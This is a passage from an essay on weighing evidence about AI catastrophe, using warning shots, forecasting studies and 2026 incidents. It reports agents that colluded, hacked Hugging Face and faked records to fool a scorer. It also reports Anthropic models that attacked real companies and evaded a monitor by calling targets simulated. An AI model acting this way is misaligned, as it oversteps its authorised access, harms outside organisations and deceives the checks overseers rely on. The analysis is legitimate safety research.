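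They contrast this with the 1967 fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. They traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line, and found that pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse. NASA changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, AI companies can't do anything similar, because they train their models instead of designing them piece by piece. When a model misbehaves, the company retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

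Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID as their example of a wasted warning. Biosecurity experts had worried for years that a dangerous virus might escape from a laboratory, and researchers still disagree about whether the pandemic began that way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of a laboratory origin should have been enough to end experiments that make viruses deadlier or more contagious. When they wrote, such research was continuing largely unrestricted, apart from an American move away from public funding.

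They also expect people to learn the wrong lesson. Only a fairly weak AI would cause a disaster that people could survive and study, so its makers could blame the disaster on that weakness. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to design a virus, companies might say that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick. But Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI disaster might still help politicians who already had a plan to restrict AI. Similarly, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks as a reason to do it, though Iraq had little to do with them.

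In 2026 other supporters of a halt to superintelligence research tried to list all the conditions for a warning shot to work. It must happen early enough to leave time for a response, and it must be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must blame AI for it and want less AI as a result, and a suitable policy must be ready to adopt. An AI-designed pandemic might fail because nobody could prove where the virus came from, and because people would want AI's help in finding a vaccine. Cyberattacks have a similar problem, since AI can also help to defend computers. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, but it wasn't clear whether the attackers had used AI.

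An event's vividness can have little to do with its value as evidence. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security community remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without touching the pipeline's controls. The company stopped the pipeline anyway, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. The attack on Colonial caused more alarm, although the Ukrainian attack was better evidence of what hackers could do to infrastructure.

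The previous section's criticism of multiplying stages also applies to estimates of whether a warning sign would help, because a long list of conditions makes success look unlikely. One forecaster put the chance that a warning shot would save an otherwise doomed world at 0.66%. The forecaster multiplied the chances that a warning shot would happen, that people worried about AI would have a good plan, that they would have enough influence to carry it out, and that the plan would make the difference. But these stages are connected, since a shocking event would itself give worried people more influence. Some could also be unnecessary, because several smaller incidents might lead to better policy without any single moment of alarm.

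The break-ins of 2026 have already made national news and started a public argument about whether companies can control their systems. But the estimate should fall only if the political response is stronger than the forecaster expected and makes a later stage less likely. Rules that made companies seal their test environments properly might prevent another break-in of the same kind, but they would do much less about systems that look for a way out.

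### When no sign appears

Some theories of AI catastrophe predict no clear warning sign. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet. On these theories, a system clever enough to defeat humanity would also know that revealing its intentions early could get it switched off. It would therefore behave well until it was sure of winning, so years of good behaviour would prove little.

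The table compares this theory with two others, using invented starting probabilities. The chance of a quiet period is 90% if AI is easy to control, 20% if it is dangerous but clumsy, and 90% if it is dangerous and hides the danger.

| Theory | Beforehand | After a quiet period | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to control | 60% | 78% | 19% |
| AI is dangerous but clumsy | 30% | 9% | 77% |
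| AI is dangerous and hides it | 10% | 13% | 3% |

The quiet period lowers the total probability that AI is dangerous from 40% to 22%, so it is evidence of safety. But the theory of hidden danger becomes slightly more probable, because the clumsy theory predicted the quiet so poorly. Hidden danger remains one-sixth as probable as AI being easy to control, however long the quiet lasts, because both theories predicted quiet equally well.

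An incident counts heavily against the theory of hidden danger, so its supporters can't treat the clumsy break-ins of 2026 as confirmation. The break-ins may still support the broader claim that AI is dangerous. Supporters can reply that today's systems are too weak to hide their intentions and that later ones will be better at it. That reply is reasonable if they say in advance roughly how capable a system must be before it starts hiding its intentions. Otherwise the theory fits both misbehaviour and good behaviour, so neither can test it. It might still be true, but its probability would have to rest entirely on other arguments.

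One concerned participant in the 2023 project would have lowered their estimate of the risk from 60% to 3% if safety evaluators concluded by the end of 2030 that AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They argued that a powerful system with bad intentions would be unlikely to show evaluators what it could do, so one that did was probably safe. They gave this finding a 6% chance, so its absence should have raised their estimate to about 64%. Most of the concerned group would have become more worried if evaluators reached that conclusion, and the group's median would have fallen from 25% to about 23% if they did not. Few people would read the evidence as this participant did, but their belief that the risk is high is testable, because the evaluators' finding would nearly refute it.

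Other concerned participants named evidence that doesn't depend on watching how a system behaves. If by 2030 most people who had thought carefully about how to make AI pursue the right goals agreed that they had a theoretical solution, the group's median would fall to 2%. If researchers built a capable language model that never described violence, and could give solid theoretical reasons why it never would, the median would fall to 8%. Several participants said that the theoretical reasons mattered most, because they would show that people understood how the model worked.

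The group thought both developments unlikely, with median probabilities of 5% and 10%. A sceptic would also find it hard to accept the first as a neutral test, because the concerned side would choose the experts who judged it. The second can be checked independently, since anyone could try to make the model describe violence.

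## Would the same signs appear if no catastrophe were coming?

People who read that AI agents have broken into a company tend to ask whether a catastrophe would begin this way. It might well, but Bayes' rule also requires an estimate of how often such break-ins would happen if no catastrophe were coming, and people ask about that much less often. Many of the disagreements described so far start with this second question, because the two sides differ on how ordinary the break-ins of 2026 were.

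Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, developed a method for addressing this neglected question, which he called analysis of competing hypotheses and described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer thought analysts tend to pick the explanation that seems most likely and then look for evidence that fits it. He told them to write all the reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then take one piece of evidence at a time and ask how well it fits each hypothesis. Evidence that fits all of them equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them and can be crossed out. Heuer compared it to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but is little help in identifying the illness.

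He also advised analysts to note anything they would have expected to see but hadn't, and to concentrate on evidence against each hypothesis, since a false one can have plenty of evidence in its favour. His table is a rough version of Bayes' rule, in which crossing out a row means giving that evidence a likelihood ratio of 1.

### How much depends on the safe futures

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and thinks that if one were coming, there would be a 90% chance of something like the Hugging Face break-in having happened by now. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 50 end in catastrophe, and 45 of those include such a break-in. How much the break-in should change the 5% estimate depends on how many of the other 950 futures also include one.

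If a break-in is 60% likely in the safe futures, 570 of them include one, and the chance of catastrophe after a break-in is 45 in 615, or 7.3%. If it is only 9% likely in the safe futures, about 86 of them include one, and the chance of catastrophe is 34.5%. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 10 in the second, although both people started at 5% and agreed about what a catastrophe would look like.

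Someone who thinks that current training methods often produce systems that cheat will give a figure closer to 60%. The figure will be lower for someone who thought companies had this under control, so the news should alarm that person more. Knowing why the break-ins happened helps in choosing between these figures.

### Two explanations and what they predict

One explanation for the breakout is that the systems have dangerous goals of their own, such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down. Another is careless task pursuit, in which a system tries so hard to finish its task that it ignores rules and harm to other people. Either way, we'd expect a capable system in a badly sealed test to break out sometimes, so by Heuer's method the breakout doesn't help us choose between the two explanations. The table lists some evidence that might.

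| What investigators can check | Dangerous goals | Careless task pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| What the actions are for | Power or survival, even when these don't help with the task | Finishing the task or raising the score |
| Whom the system deceives | People who could stop it | Whatever decides the score |
| What it does when clearly told that it is out of bounds | Continues in secret, or waits for a better chance | Usually stops, if the warning is clear enough |
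| When it breaks rules | Whenever there is a good opportunity | Mostly when it can't succeed honestly |

The explanations can overlap. A system that pursues tasks carelessly can still be unsafe, since it might seek power only because power helps with a task, and that would be enough for Carlsmith's scenario.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises studying the July break-in. Their findings, drawn from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, are described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

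Early reports, including one by The Decoder, described an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate correct answers. They spent days looking for ways to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their records and reject answers obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have got perfect scores by handing in their answers. About 60% of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

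Both this and the design of the test fit careless task pursuit well. An estimated 30 to 40% of the test's target programs could not be broken into by the required method, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The evidence on deception mostly supports the same conclusion. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries. But the fakes that investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the scorer rather than people. Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, says in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the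 agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst cases, an agent gave malicious code a misleading description.

Some findings fit less well. Agents often helped each other when it did nothing for their own scores, and some risked their own chances so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Several of these volunteers thought the scorer would reject their answers anyway, so they had less to lose, and an OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to cooperate in some situations. Even so, we wouldn't expect this behaviour from agents that narrowly pursued their own scores. Some agents also wrote about acquiring general abilities because these might be useful to the group. Thorstad doubts that AI systems would pursue power far enough to be dangerous, but this is a small example of systems seeking access they had no right to because it might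 be useful later.

More than 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack. A few agents held back on ethical grounds, including one that refused to take part and another that stopped a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the hacking, but none in which one did.

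METR's evidence has serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions in advance. The investigators could not run experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents, and they relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the records. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The agreed questions also left out whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and how training had produced their behaviour. Those answers would have been especially useful for distinguishing dangerous goals from carelessness in pursuing a task.

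### Changing the evidence to test the explanation

A third explanation is an honest mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations during security tests. It later found a fourth. The models had been attacking fictional companies in what their instructions called a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first concluded that they had probably mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

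In September Anthropic withdrew that conclusion after testing it. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package and used a security company's leaked credentials to get into the company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same computer outputs one at a time, the copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated them as real about 1% of the time.

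The researchers then restarted the model from chosen points in the incident and changed its input. At one of these points, they gave it stronger signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which its output included the possibility that the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. If the model had acted badly only because it was mistaken about the target, correcting the mistake should have improved its behavior.

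But when a line stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route to publishing the package, although in 22% of the runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. Reminding the model to attack only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. This looks more like a system that kept going with its task than one with a secret plan.

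Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless about causing harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. This account less easily explains why Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its operators wouldn't see the answer, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic was also judging its own products, though it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

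Anthropic also tested models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, giving them a task they couldn't complete honestly. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated company, but a version that researchers had trained to cheat on tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. This suggests that training which rewards cheating can lead to such attacks, though models may behave better in a simulation if they recognise it as one.

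Together, the two investigations suggest careless task pursuit, which has fairly ordinary causes. Impossible tasks, flawed training and badly sealed tests would be common in many safe futures. That is a reason to put the chance of such break-ins in safe futures closer to 60% than to 9%, and so to raise an estimate of catastrophe only modestly.

The details of the Hugging Face attack could justify a somewhat larger change. One investigator had expected a few separate escapes and was surprised by the scale of the cooperation. If large, covert groups of agents are more common in futures that lead to catastrophe than in safe ones, the scale of the cooperation raises the likelihood ratio. That seems plausible because many agents working together would be harder to control than one, but nobody has counts of such groups from which to estimate the ratio.

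The larger disagreement is about whether developers will fix this carelessness before it becomes catastrophic. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The improvement is encouraging, but 30% is still high, and a rare failure could do more damage in a more powerful system.

### Five incidents with one cause

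The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's four cases make five incidents. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiplying them gives about 7.6, which raises an estimate of 5% to 29%. But this is correct only if the incidents are independent, both in the futures that end in catastrophe and in those that don't. If one cause produced them all, so that the first incident made the other four certain, the estimate should rise only to 7.3%.

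These incidents all happened in hacking tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and the same outside company had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases. To avoid double counting, people should ask how much more likely each new incident was if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not, given the incidents they already knew about.

Suppose there are five incidents and that, after the first, each further one was 95% likely if a catastrophe was coming and 90% likely if not. Each of the last four then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. All five together raise the estimate from 5% to 8.9%, which is much closer to the 7.3% from the first incident alone than to the 29% from treating all five as independent evidence.

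What counts as one incident is also fairly arbitrary. One of Anthropic's four cases consisted of four runs of the same test, so Anthropic could have counted seven. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and treating each one as a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would make catastrophe seem practically certain.

Repeated examples still have some value when they come from companies that train their models differently, because the behaviour is then less likely to come from one company's mistake. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A list like that is good evidence that the problem is widespread. Once someone accepts this, another example of the same kind should hardly change their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

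### The lesson of the signing chimpanzees

A year before the Hugging Face incident, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warned in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that researchers were already reading too much into misbehaving AI models. They examined claims that AI systems were "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing goals their developers didn't want. They compared the research behind these claims to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

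A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs from American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she reportedly signed "water bird", as if she had invented a phrase. Such stories excited researchers, who hadn't counted how often apes would produce a sensible combination by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded full conversations with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. The chimpanzee may have learned only that making lots of signs brought food or tickles. His famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

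Summerfield and colleagues saw the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticised studies that lacked a proper comparison. In one, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects after researchers told them to. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but the result fits equally well with models following instructions. In other experiments, a model received two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems at all costs and to shut itself down. Any hesitation looked like resistance to being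 switched off. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might hesitate in the same way when choosing between two desserts, which nobody would see as a threat to humanity.

Their criticism is about likelihood ratios, although they don't put it that way. If a model merely following confusing instructions would behave just like a schemer, the behaviour has a likelihood ratio of about 1. They don't conclude that scheming is unlikely in future models, and they call for better experiments partly because they take the danger seriously.

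A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies agreed with much of this, but replied that the need for a comparison depends on the claim. A comparison is essential for claims about how *often* a model would misbehave. But one clear case can show that a model is *able* to do something complicated, and a single failure refutes a developer's claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher also defended words like "believe" and "want". If a model plays a character with beliefs and desires, those words help predict what the character will do, and most users deal with the model's usual character.

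This defence is reasonable, but it limits what the early studies can contribute to a forecast. Showing that a model *can* blackmail someone in an invented story confirms an ability many people already expected. It gives little information about how often models would do so in ordinary use, which matters more for the probability of catastrophe.

The incidents of 2026 avoid some of these problems. The models harmed real companies, and nobody had asked them to role-play a villain. METR reviewed over a thousand records, much as Terrace had, and Anthropic changed one thing at a time to see what affected the model's behaviour. Other problems remain, because the models had been told to hack *something*, and many of their tasks were impossible.

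Caution about attributing scheming to a model can also lead to mistakes. In its first, milder account, Anthropic took the model's written reasoning about a simulation at face value, which made the model look more innocent than it was. The company later said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Summerfield and colleagues had warned that researchers disagree about whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its decisions.

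### Those who search will find

Anyone who searches enough records will find something alarming. After the four incidents came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Suppose that even if no catastrophe were coming, each record had a 1 in 100 million chance of containing an alarming fluke. A search of 481 million records would then have a 99% chance of finding at least one. Finding at least one incident would therefore be almost worthless as evidence of a coming catastrophe, since it was nearly certain whether or not one was coming. People need to know how many incidents a search found, how serious they were, and how many it would have found if no catastrophe were coming.

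Most of the records probably gave Claude no chance to attack a real company, so the rate of one incident per 120 million records doesn't show how readily it misbehaves. To measure that, researchers have to count only the cases where it had the chance, and Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in most runs of the simulation that gave it one. A rare event can mean either that a system is well behaved or that it has had few opportunities to misbehave.

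Searches also miss things. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but missed a fourth because it had overlooked a set of records. Anthropic also found that one of its monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify them as harmless. Without the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. So finding nothing is good evidence of safety only if the search would probably have found a problem that was there.

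Worried researchers have a reason to publicise the worst example, and companies have a reason to prefer a mild explanation. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. This would make selective reporting harder. It would be even more useful if companies also published how many comparable tests ended without an incident.

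### When a story's early chapters come true

*AI 2027* begins in 2025 with clumsy AI agents and ever larger data centres, and moves on to the automation of coding. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. The group found that the progress it could measure was about 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of the other predictions were on track. The group was judging its own work, but the result wasn't especially flattering. The grade also doesn't cover the progress and incidents of 2026.

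If a scenario's early chapters are judged accurate, that is a reason to trust its later chapters only to the extent that rival forecasters had predicted something different for 2025.

*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and another in which the leading company slows down and people survive. The endings share every chapter until late 2027, so a correct prediction about 2025 isn't evidence for one over the other.

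Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology is also compatible with much of what happened in 2025. They expect AI to keep improving but to take decades to transform the economy. In late 2025 they and the *AI 2027* team published a joint essay on what they agreed about. Both sides expected AI systems to master most existing tests soon, and thought AI would remain a fairly normal technology until it became much more capable. Forecasters who extended recent trends would have made similar predictions for 2025 without any theory of catastrophe.

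An example with invented numbers shows how correct early predictions affect the chance of catastrophe. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to AI stalling, 50% to steady progress without catastrophe, and 10% to a story like *AI 2027* with its fatal ending. The events in the early chapters were 20% likely if AI was going to stall and 80% likely in each of the other two cases. When those events happen, the chance of the fatal story rises from 10% to 14%, and the chance of steady progress rises from 50% to 71%. Steady progress is still five times as likely as the fatal story, because the early events were equally likely in both cases.

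The chapters that the rival forecasts disagree about are more useful. In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, progress speeds up enormously within months, and the resulting systems deceive their developers about their goals. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress would speed up so abruptly or that people would lose control so easily. If these events happened, they would be much stronger evidence for the fatal ending than correct predictions about data centres and coding agents, however many of those there were.

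## What forecasters said would move them, and how far they moved

After an event, people can usually find reasons why it did or didn't surprise them. This is harder if they wrote down beforehand how likely they thought it was and how much it would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such answers in two studies, both finished well before the incidents of 2026. In effect, the forecasters committed to how they would respond to early signs of an AI catastrophe, and we can now check a few of those commitments.

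### Looking for a crux

In the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates for 2100. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The eleven concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

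Participants and researchers came up with about 250 candidate questions. The researchers chose 33 for quick forecasts and four for careful ones. For each question, people gave the chance that the event would happen and their estimate of the risk if it did. The researchers then calculated each person's estimate of the risk if the event didn't happen, since today's estimate must be the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each outcome.

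The question that most narrowed the gap between the two sides was whether safety evaluators such as METR would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves and avoid being shut down outside a test. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would leave their probability of catastrophe at 25%.

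Even a good crux like this one would leave the two sides far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for one fairly typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the concerned participant rises to 30.5% and the sceptic barely moves, so the gap grows from about 23 points to 30. If evaluators don't find them, the concerned participant falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to 19 points. On average the gap shrinks by about 1.2 points, or 5%, and for this pair all of that reduction comes from the case where evaluators don't find the abilities.

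No other question did clearly better, partly because much of the dispute is about dates. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI (extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human wellbeing) within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics put most of it later, and events before 2030 are poor evidence about risks centuries away.

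Of the questions that would be settled before 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster gave at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI by 2030, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%. If three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't move. One sceptic said their response would depend on why the researchers had changed their minds.

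Forecasters can reasonably expect trusted colleagues to notice evidence they have missed. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to update, the group's forecasts can stay the same for a long time.

Participants also disagreed about whether some events would be good or bad news. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

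### How much an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is the average amount that learning the answer would change someone's estimate, with each possible answer weighted by how likely that person thinks it is. A sign that would multiply the estimate by ten still scores low if it almost certainly won't appear, and so does a sign that everybody expects, because seeing it changes little.

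The raw scores are hard to interpret, so the researchers compared them with the score of a perfect question, one whose answer would reveal for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The best single question scored about 5% of that maximum for the median concerned participant and about 10% for the median sceptic, so even the best questions would leave most of the uncertainty in place. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a question that would score roughly 10%. A forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and would move to 3.4% if it appeared and 0.4% if it didn't.

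The median person on each side expected to learn nothing useful from six of the questions. These included whether American economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030, and whether AI would by itself write review articles for good journals and several of the most popular phone apps. Another was whether researchers would publish at least four examples of AI models pursuing goals that help with almost any task, such as gaining resources. One participant expected such examples to be easy to produce and so wouldn't learn much from them.

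### What each sign would do to the estimate

The institute's other study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), looked for better questions by asking specialists. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would be the best warnings of extinction from AI by 2100, offered $1,000 for the most valuable ideas, and turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters and eleven experts then made careful forecasts on a selection of these. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%.

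The table shows three of the signs. For each group it gives the average probability of the sign and the average relative risk, which is the number by which people would multiply their estimate if the sign appeared.

| Sign | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: relative risk | Experts: probability | Experts: relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively, by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
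| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 37% | 1.9 |

The experts thought all three signs more likely than the superforecasters did, and would raise their estimates by a smaller factor if the signs appeared. The ceiling on updates would lead us to expect this. Someone who gives a sign a 66% chance can multiply their estimate by at most about 1.5 when it appears, while someone who gives it a 32% chance can multiply theirs by up to about 3.

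The same event would raise the superforecasters' estimate by a much larger factor than the experts', but by fewer percentage points. Multiplying the superforecasters' average of 0.25% by 3.2 gives 0.8%, a rise of about half a point. Multiplying the experts' 16.8% by 1.1 gives 18.5%, a rise of 1.7 points.

Each expert saw only some of the questions, so just four to six experts answered each one. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in how informative the signs were, and they warn readers not to put much weight on the rankings.

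The 13.4 in the table depends almost entirely on one superforecaster, who gave the third sign a 0.5% chance of appearing. If it appeared, this person would raise their probability of the catastrophe a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven would on average hardly change their estimates. Three of them wouldn't change their estimates at all, and one would become less worried.

The hundredfold rise is consistent with the rules of probability, but it means the forecaster should cut their estimate by about half if the sign hasn't appeared by 2030, which they think is 99.5% likely. A 0.5% chance of the estimate rising to 10% contributes 0.05 percentage points, which is half of the original 0.1%.

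Seven superforecasters also judged every combination of four signs. Two were the second and third signs in the table. The others were that experts come to think a virus able to wipe out humanity will be possible and cheap to make, and that AI unintentionally kills more than a million people by 2050 while the world does little to prevent a repeat. The group's estimate would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four signs appeared and fall to 0.3 times that value if none did.

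By then the group's average had risen to 0.94%, so all four signs together would raise it to about 10%. Even after an AI had sought power, shut citizens out of ordinary life and killed a million people, these superforecasters would give a lower probability than the average expert gave in 2023.

All four signs together would multiply the estimate by 10.7, less than the third sign alone (13.4) or the million deaths alone (23.2), mostly because the researchers averaged single signs and combinations differently. For single signs, they averaged each person's multiplier, so one person with a tiny starting estimate could dominate the result. For combinations, they averaged the probabilities first and then divided, which gives more weight to the people with the highest estimates. Neither kind of average describes a typical superforecaster. Across all the questions about events before 2030, the middle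 half of the superforecasters' multipliers lay between 1 and 1.5.

The experts didn't expect to learn much before 2030 either. Questions about events up to 2030 would settle 0.6% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 5.9% for questions about 2040 to 2070. The most informative question was whether anyone would have built a safe AI with broad, human-like abilities by 2070.

### Which signs have appeared

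McCaslin and colleagues wrote detailed criteria for each sign, so we can compare the criteria with events up to late 2026. No panel has officially ruled on the signs, and some criteria are open to dispute.

The deceptive AI has most likely appeared already. Any one of three events would meet its criteria: an inquiry into an AI's unintended action finds that the AI may have deceived its developers; an unintended action causes at least $10,000 of damage, and experts conclude that the AI hid its plan; or a top company reports that one of its leading models behaved deceptively. OpenAI did roughly the last of these in December 2024, when its safety report on a model called o1 classed a small share of the model's answers as deceptive.

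The attack on Hugging Face may also meet the criteria, because some agents faked entries in their own records, though mostly to fool an automated scorer.

The superforecasters may not have had such a mild event in mind. The study's one-line summary describes the sign as a *costly incident* after which developers or experts conclude that the AI was deceptive. The full criteria are much looser, and a sentence in a safety report can meet them. A superforecaster who said they would triple their estimate was presumably averaging over all the events that meet the criteria, from that sentence to a disaster. They could reasonably triple it after a serious case and hardly change it after a trivial one.

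Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that this problem affects many such questions. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine an alarming version of the event, while a sceptic imagines one that only technically meets the criteria. They can then answer the same question differently without disagreeing about any particular event.

The power-seeking sign has only partly appeared. The criteria list several kinds of behaviour, including hacking and getting around developers' limits, and OpenAI's agents did both. But the criteria also require that the developers try to disable or destroy the AI system, and that the system cost at least $5 million to build. Stopping a test or cutting off internet access probably doesn't count as either disabling or destroying it.

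The 2023 project asked almost the same question, with a deadline of 2030 and a cost of $10 million. The median sceptic gave the event a 5% chance and said it would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%. The concerned group gave it a 30% chance and said they would go from 25% to 30%. This warning sign would have appeared if OpenAI had tried to destroy the model after the attack.

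No publicly known event comes close to meeting the criteria for the third sign, such as AI systems restricting the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months. The criteria don't require the AI to disobey anyone, so a government that deliberately used AI to ban millions of people from travelling would qualify, although that would be better evidence about the government than about whether people can control AI.

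The 2023 project's best crux is also still unresolved, because METR's investigation of the attack didn't establish whether the model could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

### How steady the promises were

A forecaster's statement about how far an event would move them is a good test only if they would have given roughly the same answer on another day. The superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* had answered most of the questions two months earlier, spending about a minute on each. For events before 2030, how informative they found a question the first time was almost uncorrelated with how informative they found it the second time (0.03). Their answers about later events were much more consistent.

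For example, one question was whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would double every two years until 2030. In the quick round, every superforecaster who answered thought this would give them no information about the risk of extinction. In the careful round, it was their second most informative question about events before 2030. The person behind the 13.4 also changed their mind, rating the third sign at 1.8% of the value of a crystal ball in the quick round and 25% in the careful round.

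Conditional forecasts are difficult even for skilled people. Many of the forecasters first gave numbers that exceeded the ceiling on updates, implying that AI was more likely to cause extinction *after* the sign appeared than to cause extinction at all. The survey software flagged these answers and prompted forecasters to correct them, but it couldn't detect consistent answers that were poorly thought out.

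Forecasters in the 2023 project were asked about dangerous abilities twice, in nearly the same words, once with about ten minutes to answer and once with about an hour. The median sceptic would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.25% if evaluators found the abilities when given ten minutes to answer, and at 1% when given an hour. The concerned group's probability that evaluators would find them fell from 40% to 25%.

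The format of a question can matter far more than this. Alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament, the institute surveyed members of the public about extinction from AI. Respondents typically answered a few per cent when asked for a percentage, but less than one in a million when asked for odds and given examples of other very rare events.

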